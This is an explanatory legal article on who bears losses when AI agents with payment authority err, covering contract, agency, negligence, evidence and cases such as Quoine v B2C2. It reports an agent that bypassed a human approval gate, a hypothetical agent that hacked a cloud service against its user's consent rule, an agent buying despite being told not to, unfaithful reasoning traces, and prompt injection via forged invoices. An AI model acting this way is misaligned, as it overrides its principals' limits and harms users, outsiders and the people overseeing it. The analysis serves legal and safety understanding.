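# Liability for losses caused by AI agents with financial authority: how courts and regulators judge permissions and monitoring

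## Financial authority in software and the questions a court asks

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. Companies use agents to pay suppliers and manage cash, and consumers use them to shop, book travel and pay bills. When an agent picks the wrong payee, spends more than its user wanted or pays a forged invoice, no general statute in the United States or England determines who bears the loss. Judges and regulators instead apply older law on contract, agency, negligence, payments and financial firms. They have few precedents, and the Solicitors Journal, reviewing decisions from several common-law countries, found none directly on point.

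The deployer is the person or organisation that puts an agent to work and gives it access to money. The developer builds the underlying model or the agent product. Often an integrator connects the agent to the deployer's systems and sets its initial configuration. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) convened more than 20 lawyers, officials and academics to study the subject, and its *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) lists seven categories of party, including separate ones for toolmakers, platforms and injured outsiders. The number of parties adds to the difficulty of assigning liability, because each can blame another.

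### How software comes to hold spending power

A user gives the agent a goal in ordinary language. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) explains that the model then breaks the goal into smaller tasks and completes them by calling on tools, meaning outside programs and websites. One tool might search the internet and another might open a company's records. A third might submit the user's credentials and carry out a financial transaction, which allows the agent to spend money as well as plan. The bank receives a valid password or access key but usually cannot see the goal or instructions behind it.

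Deployers restrict this power in several ways, and the differences matter when money is lost. An instructed limit is a restriction given to the agent in words, such as "ask me before you spend more than $500". The agent must interpret those words along with everything else it reads, and it can misread or disregard them. A technical limit is enforced by a system outside the agent. If a bank caps each payment at $500, a payment of $501 fails however the agent interpreted its instructions. An approval gate holds a transaction until a person approves it.

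A gate that an agent can bypass is, in practice, an instructed limit. A member of the IMDA group described an agent that had repaired a fault in a company's software and needed the head of engineering's approval to release the repair. The head of engineering was off work in another time zone, and the agent found a way around the approval step and released the repair without approval.

This gap between permission and power is familiar to lawyers. Kolt cites the fiduciary-law scholar Tamar Frankel, who observed that people entrusted with power can always use it for more purposes than they are supposed to. An employer who gives a bookkeeper the company chequebook relies on the bookkeeper's judgement, and on the prospect of dismissal or prosecution, to prevent unauthorised payments. Kolt doubts that rewards and penalties would have the same effect on software. That leaves the deployer to rely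 on technical limits, gates the agent cannot bypass, and human monitoring.

Older automation, such as a standing order (autopay in the US), gave users much less to worry about because the customer fixed the payee and the schedule, and the bank's computer followed them. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from a US trade group for retail banks, contrasts an instruction to pay the electricity bill on the 15th with an instruction to find and buy the best laptop under $500 for a 13-year-old. In the second case, the customer authorises a purchase in advance, subject to conditions, and the agent picks the product, the seller and the price. The customer takes no part at the moment of payment. Participants at the association's 2025 symposium reported that logistics companies and heating and air-conditioning contractors were already using back-office AI to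 manage vendor payments.

A fixed-rule trading program is more like an AI agent, because it acts quickly and nobody approves its individual trades. But it buys or sells when conditions written in advance are met. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, adds that such a program is usually confined to one institution, venue and strategy, with brokers or exchanges between it and the other party. After a bad trade, an investigator can read the rule and ask its programmer what it was for, but there may be no such rule behind an AI agent's bad payment.

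Sources disagree on which software counts as an agent. The Consumer Bankers Association excludes autopay and rule-based trading from its definition of agentic AI. Gong asks whether software can start or materially shape a transaction under delegated authority, so a simple script with access to a wallet may qualify, while a sophisticated chatbot that cannot spend does not. Gong's test is the better starting point for deciding who bears a loss, because the power to transact creates the exposure. The bankers' distinction becomes relevant later, when a court asks what the deployer could have foreseen.

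### Five kinds of loss

The most ordinary kind of error is an honest one, in which the agent stays within its permissions but gets the job wrong. The Consumer Bankers Association imagines a shopper who asks for five apples and receives five pounds of them. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) describes a real case in which a trading bot sent $250,000 instead of a small tip. The user's natural claim is first against whoever received the money, then against the agent's supplier. Many users will also call their bank, whether or not it did anything wrong. *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (Michelle, 2026) reports that major US banks are telling customers they could bear the cost themselves.

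An agent may also exceed its instructions, for example by buying from a type of merchant its user had not approved. The merchant may then sue the deployer for the price, and the deployer may argue that the agent had no authority to make the purchase. Alternatively, the deployer may pay the merchant and sue the developer or integrator for supplying an agent that ignored a clear limit.

The third kind comes from fraudsters. They can alter invoices, take over a working agent, or publish a fake payment app that harvests bank details. They can also use prompt injection, which means planting text that an agent reads and follows as an instruction. The fraudster is the obvious defendant but is rarely available, so the deployer pursues others, typically the bank that made the transfers and the companies that built or installed the agent. A genuine supplier whose invoice the fraudster altered may still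 claim payment from the deployer.

A malfunction occurs when part of the system breaks, and the leading example involves fixed-rule software. Quoine, which ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, failed to update some security credentials, which cut its system off from outside price data. Trades with a market maker called B2C2 then went through automatically at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine wanted the trades undone, but Singapore's Court of Appeal held them binding in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). A majority looked at what the programmer of B2C2's software knew when writing it, and the programmer had not known of any mistake.

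In disputes like that one, the counterparty tries to enforce the deal against the operator, and the operator looks for a supplier to share the loss. On English law, Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports an expert panel's view that developers are more likely to be sued the more their systems do without human input.

The last kind of loss falls on an outsider who never chose to use the agent. In IMDA's hypothetical, Alice uses a personal-assistant agent from Company Y. She stores her card details, with a payment limit, in a document on a cloud service, and tells the agent to check with her before any purchase or other high-impact step. She asks it to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight. The cloud service is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into it. Its written reasoning shows that it classed this as a step requiring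 Alice's consent, but went ahead because she was asleep and the class might fill up. The cloud company suffers further downtime, other customers' documents become public, and some of those customers lose money to identity thieves.

Alice's spending limit made no difference because it applied to the card, and the damage came through the browser. The cloud company and its customers would seek compensation from Company Y, the model's developer and perhaps Alice. The customers have no contract with any of the three.

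### Who can be liable, and under what law

None of these claimants can sue the agent. People and companies have legal personality, which is the capacity to own property, owe duties and appear in court as a party, but software does not. A judgment against a program with no assets would be worth nothing anyway. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) states the American position in its title. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US case law, calls computer programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Kolt points out that the Restatement qualifies this with "at present", and that some scholars would treat sophisticated software as a legal agent, though they remain in the minority.

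English lawyers start from the same place. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a non-binding statement called *Liability for AI Harms under the Private Law of England and Wales*. According to the law firm Freshfields, it reasons that an AI system cannot itself be liable, so the law must allocate responsibility among people and organisations. Courts were doing this long before AI. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), a driver dealt only with an automatic machine at the entrance to a car park, but the contract was still between the driver and the operator. In *Tyndaris v MMWWVWM* (2020), a dispute over an AI-run investment strategy, the Solicitors Journal notes that the claims were between the investment manager and its counterparty in the usual way. Lawyers use the term "attribution" for linking the software's act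 to a particular person or company.

Once a claimant has somebody to sue, they need a legal ground, and the first to consider is contract. A contract is a set of promises that a court will enforce, and it can state in advance who pays if an agent goes wrong. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, contracts will often have allocated the risk of AI mistakes already. But as a rule only the parties can enforce a contract, which doesn't help the customers in Alice's case. The stronger party also tends to write the terms. Company Y's terms, for example, made users responsible for whatever the agent did.

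The law of agency covers situations where one person, the principal, authorises another, the agent, to act for them with outsiders. "AI agent" is an engineering term, and calling a program an agent does not make it one in law, though courts may borrow agency rules to decide whether the program's actions bind its user.

Negligence covers careless conduct, and often decides the matter where no contract does. The claimant has to prove four things:

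- The defendant owed the claimant a duty to take reasonable care.
- The defendant breached that duty by doing less than a reasonable person would have done.
- The breach caused the harm.
- The harm is a loss for which the law gives compensation, and is not too remote from the breach.

Each of these can be hard with AI agents. The IMDA group doubted that Company Y was close enough to the cloud company to owe it a duty, and several members thought it might be impossible to find out why an agent had acted as it did.

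A banking or securities regulator can act against a firm for breaking the rules that apply to it, even if no victim has sued. According to the Solicitors Journal, regulators will probably look first to a financial institution's board and senior managers. The Solicitors Journal also cautions that a regulator's finding does not settle a private claim, because a firm can be accountable to its regulator without owing compensation to a particular customer.

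### The distributor's lost weekend

In a hypothetical case, a distributor uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers' invoices. It has told the agent to seek approval for any payment above $25,000, but the bank credential it gave the agent allows payments of up to $250,000 each. A fraudster gets altered invoices to the agent, falsely marked as approved, and the agent sends the fraudster $40,000 every four hours over a weekend.

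| Time | Event | Total paid out |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 18:00 | First payment | $40,000 |
| Friday 22:00 | Second payment | $80,000 |
| Saturday 02:00 | Third payment; an alert goes to an inbox | $120,000 |
| Saturday 06:00 to Sunday 14:00 | Nine more payments | $480,000 |
| Monday 09:00 | Somebody reads the alert | $480,000 |

Each payment was $15,000 over the limit in the agent's instructions but less than a sixth of the bank's cap, so the cap stopped none of them. There was no true approval gate, since nothing outside the agent held a payment until a person approved it. It is arguable whether the agent exceeded its instructions, because the distributor told it to get approval and the invoices indicated that approval had been given. Nobody read the alert for 55 hours.

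A court would take the dispute in roughly this order:

1. What permissions did the agent have, and what did it do with them? The distributor will point to $25,000 and the bank to $250,000, and the records have to show what the agent received and which limits were in force.
2. Whose act was each payment? The distributor's position against its bank is much weaker if the law treats the transfers as its own.
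3. Which payment and financial-services rules apply? They differ between consumer and business accounts, and may settle the loss between bank and customer before anybody asks who was careless.
4. Were the permissions too wide, given that the credential allowed ten times the amount the agent could spend without approval?
5. Was the monitoring adequate, when the only alert went to an inbox that nobody read at weekends?
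6. Can the distributor recover anything from the developer or the integrator?
7. How much of the $480,000 did each failure cause, and how should the court divide it? Nine of the twelve payments, worth $360,000, came after the alert.

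## Proving what the agent was allowed to do and what it did

The distributor can produce a genuine instruction with a $25,000 threshold, and its bank can produce a genuine credential that allows ten times as much. Before deciding what follows from them, a court needs a reliable account of the agent's permissions and actions over the weekend. The obvious source is an audit log, a time-stamped record of what the agent received, decided and did, and of who changed its permissions, though there may be no single log because the distributor, integrator, developer and bank each record only their own part.

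Aashis Luitel gives an example in Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026). A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. The retailer has an order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. Each record may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task. Matching them can also be hard because companies may label the same customer differently.

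### Records of permission

A court would start with the exact wording of the agent's instructions in force at the time. The distributor's written payment policy is only indirect evidence, because the agent may never have received it. A copy of the text sent to the model at 18:00 on Friday, with a history of who edited it and when, is much better evidence. If a manager had raised the approval threshold to $50,000 on Thursday to clear a backlog, none of the $40,000 payments would have needed approval.

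Many online services give an application an access token, which works like a key, after the user approves the connection once. Luitel points out that the token may still permit a purchase weeks later, when the user's current instruction is only to search. The court therefore needs to know what the token allowed, who requested those permissions and when the token expired.

The bank's settings and its list of refused payments are evidence of the technical limits. A refusal is good evidence that a limit worked, but the absence of refusals proves little here because no payment was close to $250,000.

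The two figures conflict less than they seem to, because the distributor gave the lower one to its software as an instruction and arranged the higher one with its bank. The bank probably never saw the instruction. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) describes the same problem in consumer shopping. The instruction is therefore weak evidence against the bank, but much stronger evidence against an integrator that wrote it into the agent's configuration.

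The integrator could still argue that the $25,000 threshold was never a firm limit. The payment history and emails from the set-up period would help to settle this. If the agent had paid several $30,000 invoices without approval and the finance team had not objected, the distributor would struggle to show that the threshold was firm.

Approval records can also conflict. The altered invoices carried a mark of approval, and the agent's log may accurately show that the agent read it. But if the distributor's approval system has no matching entry, the mark was false. The best evidence is a record that the agent could not create or edit, showing who approved the payment and what that person saw. Someone who saw only a familiar supplier's name and "$40,000" did not knowingly approve a new bank account.

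### Records of what happened

*Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (Gong, Samawi and Medda, 2026) divides the evidence into what exists before a payment and what exists after it. The first group includes the agent's identity, mandate, limits and approvals. The second includes the bank's response, the settlement reference and proof that the goods or services arrived. A firm needs records from both groups to prove that the agent had authority to make the payment and that the payment went through.

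In the distributor's case, the bank's records will prove that twelve transfers were made and where the money went. To find out why the agent made them, an investigator needs the invoices in their original digital form, because a printout can omit hidden text that the agent read. The investigator also needs every request the agent sent to another program and every reply. Even these records may be incomplete. Gong and colleagues caution that a control system's records cannot prove that nothing bypassed it. The agent in IMDA's anecdote bypassed its approval step, for example, and that step's log might have shown no sign of a problem.

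The record of an alert should include at least the time it was delivered and the time it was read. For example, the mail server can show that an alert arrived at 02:00 on Saturday, and account activity may show who opened it on Monday. Without those times, a court cannot decide whether somebody should have been watching.

The last item is revocation, which means withdrawing the agent's permission and notifying those who rely on it. Telling an agent to stop does not cancel its credential, so the useful records are those showing the request to the bank, the bank's acknowledgement and the time the credential stopped working. The bank's terms may specify how a customer must give notice. In this case, the distributor did not stop the payments. They ended on Sunday at 14:00, 19 hours before anybody read the alert, and the log should help to explain why.

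### Asking the agent, or running it again

If an agent is asked why it made a payment, its explanation may be plausible but false. A language model generates that explanation in the same way as any other text. It can draw on whatever remains of the conversation, but it has no record of the internal calculations that led to the payment.

Reasoning that the agent wrote before it acted, as in Alice's case, is better evidence than an explanation it gives afterward, because nobody had yet asked it to justify itself. But it can still omit what influenced the result. In 2025 Anthropic researchers put hints in test questions and found that when the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet model used a hint, it mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. A court could still treat the reasoning as evidence of what a person monitoring the agent could have read.

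Running the agent again may not reproduce what it did. Models usually choose their words with some randomness, so identical inputs can lead to different actions. The developer may also have updated or withdrawn the model, and the websites and files it consulted may have changed. If an expert restores the saved inputs and the agent pays the forged invoice in 140 of 200 trials, that is evidence that the forgery was usually enough to cause payment, but it does not prove what caused the payment on Friday night.

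Gong and colleagues avoid part of this problem by letting the model propose payments but not release them. A separate program with fixed rules decides whether to release the money by checking the payee, amount, approvals and policy version, and it records a reason code. An auditor can rerun that check on the saved inputs and should get the same answer. This shows why the system permitted the payment, but not why the model proposed it. The researchers tested their prototype on 48 artificial scenarios without a live language model, so its performance in a working finance department is unknown.

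### Signed payment mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is intended to give merchants and payment companies evidence of what the user authorised. It relies on digital signatures, which let a recipient check who signed a document and whether anybody has altered it since. The specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses a checkout mandate for what the agent is buying and a payment mandate for how it will pay.

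If the user is present, the process works as follows:

1. The merchant signs a description of the purchase and sends it to the agent.
2. The agent passes the proposed mandates to a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on fixed code instead of a language model.
3. The user reviews the purchase there and approves it, which produces the signed mandates.
4. The merchant checks the checkout mandate, and the payment companies check the payment mandate. A digital fingerprint of the purchase ties the two together.
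5. The merchant and the payment companies issue receipts for what they accepted or rejected.

A user who will be absent approves "open" mandates in advance, with constraints such as a maximum price. Open mandates name the agent's signing key and should expire as soon as the task allows. The agent later signs "closed" mandates for a particular purchase, and the other parties use fixed code to check that these meet the constraints.

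In a dispute, an investigator verifies the signatures, recalculates the fingerprint and matches the receipts to the mandates. If everything agrees, the specification treats the mandates as evidence of "what the user, and each role saw". It would then be hard for a merchant to change the price afterwards or for a user to deny having set a $500 ceiling. AP2's introductory page uses stronger terms, describing a "non-repudiable, cryptographic audit trail", which the signers cannot credibly disown. But the protocol also accepts signatures from trusted agent providers in place of the user's, and in those cases the record proves only that the provider vouched for the user's consent.

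A valid signature also doesn't prove that the user understood the mandate. The agent drafts the mandate after interpreting what the user wants, and the specification does not cover how it makes that interpretation. Suppose the shopper in the Consumer Bankers Association's example asks for five apples, the agent writes "five pounds", and the shopper taps "approve" without noticing. The record would be sound evidence that the shopper consented to the order, even though it was not what they had asked for.

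A valid mandate also does not prove that the purchase was what the user wanted. Each constraint needs a fixed method of evaluation, which is easy for "under $500" and very hard for "the best laptop for a 13-year-old". The specification does not cover dispute resolution, so it does not settle who pays. It also does not cover how long the parties must keep the records or how they retrieve them, so the mandate may be gone by the time somebody needs it.

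The standards are still developing. Google has contributed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, where a group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is preparing specifications. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, is working on a way to share what the consumer authorised. A comparable mandate for invoices would have let the distributor's bank check each payment against the $25,000 threshold.

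### Who must prove it, and what if the records are missing?

In an ordinary civil case, the claimant must prove that the facts it relies on are more likely than not to be true. A seller who wants to hold a distributor to an agent's order must prove that the agent had authority. A distributor that sues its integrator must prove what the integrator did wrong.

Payment law sometimes shifts this burden. Under the US Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the bank must prove that a disputed transfer was authorised, but the Act protects consumers, so it does not help the distributor, which is a business. The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 require the payment provider to prove that it authenticated the payment and recorded it accurately. Under those regulations, a record that the credential was used is not necessarily enough to prove authorisation, which could matter a great deal when an agent holds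 the credential.

Missing logs hurt whichever side needs them to meet its burden of proof, but they do not automatically show that the other side is hiding something. In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party should have preserved electronic information for litigation but lost it because it did not take reasonable steps to keep it. If the information is irreplaceable and its loss harms the opponent, the judge can order measures to repair the harm. The judge can tell a jury to presume that the information was unfavourable only if the party intended to deprive its opponent of it. A supplier that routinely deleted a log before anybody expected a claim will rarely have had that intent. English judges have more freedom to draw common-sense inferences, but they too will consider whether there is an innocent explanation.

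Suppliers hold much of the evidence. The developer may be the only company that knows which model version ran on Friday, and the integrator may hold the configuration history. US litigants can demand documents within an opponent's possession, custody or control, and can subpoena companies outside the case. English courts can order a non-party to disclose documents likely to support one side's case or damage the other's, if disclosure is necessary to decide the claim fairly or save costs. These powers cannot recover deleted files, so on Monday morning the distributor should ask every supplier to preserve its records. The distributor would be better placed if its contracts already required suppliers to keep logs and hand them over.

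The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents acting for users under limited, revocable authority to keep real-time records of what they do. According to Fortune, it would not expressly require a verifiable chain of evidence across the agent's provider, the retailer and the payment service.

### Getting machine records into court

A party offering a log must also authenticate it by showing that it is what the party claims. Federal Rule of Evidence 901 requires only enough evidence for a jury to reasonably find the item genuine. A witness who knows the system can provide this, and Rule 902 allows written certificates for some electronic records. Under Rule 901(b)(9), a party can also use evidence that a process or system "produces an accurate result".

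Litigants seldom rely on that last route. A Texas Law Review essay, *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, found only 19 federal opinions discussing it between January 2020 and April 2026. The party offering the evidence had used the rule in two of them, while thirteen mentioned a knowledgeable witness as a possible route. Certificates can fail if they lack detail. A Mississippi court refused to treat data from a UPS truck as self-authenticating because the certificates did not address the accuracy of the system that produced it. The distributor would do well to find an engineer who can explain how the agent's log works, including how its clock works and who can edit the log.

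An authentic record can still be inaccurate. English courts have traditionally presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence otherwise. The Post Office used records from its Horizon accounting system to pursue sub-postmasters for missing money, and in *Bates v Post Office* (2019) the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls. A party challenging an agent's log should therefore ask for error reports and known faults as well as the log.

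US rule-makers have considered a stricter test for some AI evidence. Proposed Rule 707 would apply where a party offers AI output without an expert witness and the same statement from a person would count as expert testimony. The party would have to show that the output rests on sufficient data and reliable methods. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) stresses that the rule is narrow. A log showing that the agent sent $40,000 at 18:00 would probably fall outside it, because the log records an event. An AI analysis concluding that an invoice was genuine could fall within the rule if a party offered it to prove that conclusion.

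The proposal is not in force. After public comment, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) declined in May to advance it and revised the draft so that it would ordinarily require an expert to explain the system. The earliest the rule could take effect is December 2029, according to the Texas Law Review essay. In September, U.S. Courts (2026) listed the rule as still under consideration, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project.

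A separate working draft, Rule 901(c), deals with fabricated evidence. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that a party alleging an AI fake would first need evidence of fabrication, such as inconsistent timestamps or gaps in the record of who held the file. The other side would then have to prove that the item was more likely than not authentic. The draft would not apply to a party that offers a fake to prove it is fake, so it would not stop a distributor from presenting the fraudster's invoices as forgeries.

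### The evidence from the distributor's weekend

| Item | What it shows | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to seek approval above $25,000 | The restriction the distributor gave the agent | An old copy may omit later changes, and the bank may never have seen it |
| Configuration history | Who changed the agent's instructions or permissions, and when | A shared login can hide the person responsible |
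| Credential allowing $250,000 per payment | What the bank's system would accept | A high cap does not prove that the distributor wanted payments of that size |
| Bank's transfer records | Twelve payments of $40,000, with times and destination | Valid credentials do not prove that a person approved the payments |
| Altered invoices in original form | What the agent received, including any hidden text | A printout may look harmless |
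| Approval system's records | Whether a person approved each invoice | A missing entry could reflect an approval given by email or a fault in the system |
| Agent's action log | The order in which it read files and requested transfers | It may omit actions outside the logged system, or use a different time zone |
| Agent's explanation | What it wrote about its reasons | It may be a plausible story that leaves out the real cause |
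| Repeat trials | How often a similar set-up pays the forged invoice | The model or its surroundings may have changed |
| Alert and mailbox records | Delivery on Saturday at 02:00 and reading on Monday at 09:00 | Delivery does not prove that anybody saw the alert, and an opened message may have gone unread |
| Revocation request and bank's reply | When the distributor withdrew permission and the bank knew | The payments had already stopped, so revocation may wrongly appear to have ended them |

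## Deciding whose act the transaction was

The records in the distributor's case will show that its AI agent requested twelve payments of $40,000. A court must then decide whether those requests were legally the distributor's own acts. Lawyers offer three approaches. The simplest treats the AI agent as a tool, so whatever it does is the act of its user. A court could instead apply agency law by analogy and ask whether the software stayed within the authority its user had given it. Or the court could treat the company that runs the software as the user's legal agent.

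The answers differ most when an AI agent does something its user did not want. If the AI is treated as a tool, the user needs a legal ground to escape the transaction. If it is treated as the user's agent and lacked authority, the user may not be bound at all. If the provider is the agent, the user may still have to honour the deal but gains a strong claim against the provider.

### The agent as a tool

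The Restatement (Third) of Agency takes the first view, that a program is an instrument and so cannot be an agent. If the program malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user anticipated, the consequences for the user are the same as those of any other faulty instrument.

The best argument for this rule is that the user chose the machine and profits from it. If users could keep an agent's good bargains and disown the bad ones, nobody could safely trade with a machine. English judges have reasoned similarly. In *Software Solutions Partners* (2007), insurers agreed their criteria with a software company, and brokers typed in customers' details. The program then priced the risk and issued a policy without asking the insurer. The High Court held that the policy bound the insurer, even if the insurer did not yet know about it.

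In the United States, the tool view underlies the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it. The Act uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that can act without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, an electronic agent can form a contract with a person or with another electronic agent, and two electronic agents can do so even if no individual knew what the agents were doing. The drafters explained that the intention needed for a contract comes from programming and using the machine.

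Under Section 9, an electronic record, such as an order, is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, and the other side can prove this in any manner. Under the drafters' commentary, the acts of a person's electronic agent count as the person's own. One of their examples is a computer that sends a purchase order when stock runs low.

Under these provisions, a party can use evidence of a security procedure, such as a password check, to show who sent an order, but the Act attaches no presumption to that evidence, and the other side can respond with evidence of forgery. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), who are promoting their own registration system for agents, write in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current protocols can show that an AI agent had technical permission to act, but not what legal authority it acted under or who is responsible for it.

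The Act also excludes transactions governed by the parts of the Uniform Commercial Code on cheques and funds transfers. Section 9 could therefore help a supplier enforce an order that the distributor's agent placed, but it would not decide whether the bank could charge the distributor's account for the twelve payments. That depends on payment law's own tests of authorisation.

Another difficulty is that the drafters had simpler software in mind. They assumed that a program could act only within its preset programming. They did foresee programs that would learn and devise new instructions, and they left courts to adapt the definition to them. An AI agent probably fits the wording of section 14, but the deployer's intention is harder to find in the programming when the deployer wrote none of it and the model chose the seller and the price.

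In New York, a party can rely on the federal E-SIGN Act, which protects contracts made through electronic agents if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. A New York court must therefore use other law to decide whether the action is attributable to that person.

An international text is more direct. In July 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has no force until a country enacts it. Article 7 covers attribution:

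- If the parties have agreed a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions, that procedure applies between them.
- Otherwise, the action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose.
- A party cannot defeat attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected.
- Other law determines the legal consequences, including liability.

The second rule could be hard to apply where one company supplies an agent, another hosts it and a third deploys it. In the guide published with the model law, UNCITRAL (2025) directs judges to look for the person with the strongest link to the action. Relevant facts include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. On those facts, the distributor is the obvious candidate because it deployed the agent on its own bills. The guide does not rule out a claim by the distributor against whoever designed or operated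 the system.

### Escaping a bargain that nobody intended

A deployer that accepts that the transaction was its own act may still argue that it was a mistake. Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act offers limited relief for changes and errors in transmission. If the parties agreed to use a procedure for detecting errors and only one followed it, that party can avoid the effect of an error that the other would have caught by following it.

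Individuals have a further right when they deal with another party's electronic agent. Someone who types 1,000 instead of 100 can undo the order if the system gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The buyer must report the error promptly, take reasonable steps to return the goods and not have benefited from them. The drafters confined this right to human errors, so the shopper whose own agent turned five apples into five pounds of apples would have to rely on the contract and the ordinary law of mistake.

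The leading case on mistake between machines is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). As well as running the cryptocurrency exchange, Quoine placed most of the standing orders on it. B2C2 was another market maker, meaning a firm that continually offers to buy and sell. The trades followed from a chain of automatic steps:

1. On 13 April 2017, Quoine's failure to update its credentials left its own market-making program without outside prices, so the program stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin.
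2. Other traders gradually used up the existing orders. By 19 April, very few remained.
3. Quoine's system calculated from this thin market that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay. It automatically bought ether for them at the best available price.
4. B2C2's software normally worked out its prices from other orders on the exchange. Without enough of them, it fell back on a preset "deep price" of 10 bitcoin for each unit of ether.
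5. Thirteen trades went through at or just below that price, when the market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. B2C2 received roughly 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12.

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine's terms described a filled order as irreversible, and the court found no other term that allowed the cancellation. Quoine therefore had to show that a mistake had invalidated the trades.

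In Singapore, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a term and the other actually knew of the mistake. A court can also set a contract aside if the other party ought to have known and behaved unconscionably. The majority thought Quoine's customers had mistakenly assumed that the exchange would work properly, which was not a mistake about a term. The judges still considered whose knowledge would have mattered, since nobody at either firm knew about the trades as they happened.

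The judges looked at what the programmer knew. B2C2's software was deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input, so they could trace the price back to the person who had set it, B2C2 director Maxime Boonen. The test was whether Boonen had written the program with actual or constructive knowledge that only a mistaken trader would ever accept the deep price, and had acted to take advantage of the mistake. Boonen had first chosen a very high figure, then cut it to 50 and finally to 10. The deep price was mainly meant to keep the software running if orders ran out and to protect B2C2 in unusual conditions. The defence failed because Boonen thought such a trade unlikely and had not considered in detail how one might happen.

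The majority would also have counted knowledge acquired after Boonen finished programming but before the trades, including that of anyone running the program. A trader who discovers a fault and leaves the software on to profit from it could therefore lose the benefit of the trades. This part of the ruling carries over easily to AI agents because it depends on what a person knew and did.

Jonathan Mance dissented. He agreed that the customers had not been mistaken about a term, but he would have used the court's more flexible power to set the trades aside. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and he asked what Boonen would have thought on learning of the trades and the circumstances around them. Boonen's email to Quoine the next morning, with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown", was good evidence of this. The majority considered the email irrelevant to what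 Boonen knew before the trades, but Mance thought it showed that any human trader would have recognised a fundamental error at once.

The majority answered that both sides had chosen to trade without a final chance to check the terms, and a court should not give them one afterwards. This argument is strong for trades on an exchange, where the next trade may depend on the one before, but weaker for a one-off sale that the parties could easily reverse.

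The majority's test works poorly when no programmer determined the response in advance. Suppose a buyer's agent misplaces a decimal point and offers $40,000 for goods worth $400, and the seller's AI agent accepts. The developer trained the seller's model for thousands of uses, the integrator wrote general instructions, and the seller told the agent to get good prices. None of them chose to accept this offer or knew of the mistake. If only their knowledge counts, the seller could keep the money, although the seller would probably have to return it if a human sales clerk had accepted the offer.

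The Quoine trial judge anticipated this difficulty and expected the law to develop for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* raises the same problem of whose mental state is relevant when nobody takes part at the moment of contracting. The majority tied its test to deterministic programs, so a Singapore court could choose a different test for AI agents. Judges in England and the United States do not have to follow the decision.

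Mance's approach suits AI agents better. A judge can ask what a reasonable person aware of the circumstances would have recognised, without finding a programmer who chose the price. But traders have less certainty, and a deal is harder to set aside once somebody else has bought the goods. If the seller's agent wrote in its log that the offer was probably a typing error and then quickly accepted it, a judge would also have to decide whether to treat that entry as the seller's knowledge, a question that did not arise in Quoine.

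UNCITRAL's model law reaches a similar result through article 8, which countries can choose to leave out. The other party cannot rely on an automated action if the party responsible for the system could not reasonably have expected the action, and the other party knew, or should have known, that it was unexpected. In the $40,000 example, the buyer would have a good case on both points. The article also covers third-party interference, so it could apply if somebody used prompt injection to make an agent place an absurd order.

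The buyer's position may weaken as businesses become familiar with agents. A company that has read about agents misplacing decimal points will struggle to argue that it could not have expected such an error. The parties can also contract out of article 8. In *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms for businesses that want to settle such matters in advance.

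### When the software gives wrong information

An agent can also cause a loss by giving a customer false information. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts the best-known example, *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024). After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot said customers could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada had no such policy and refused the refund.

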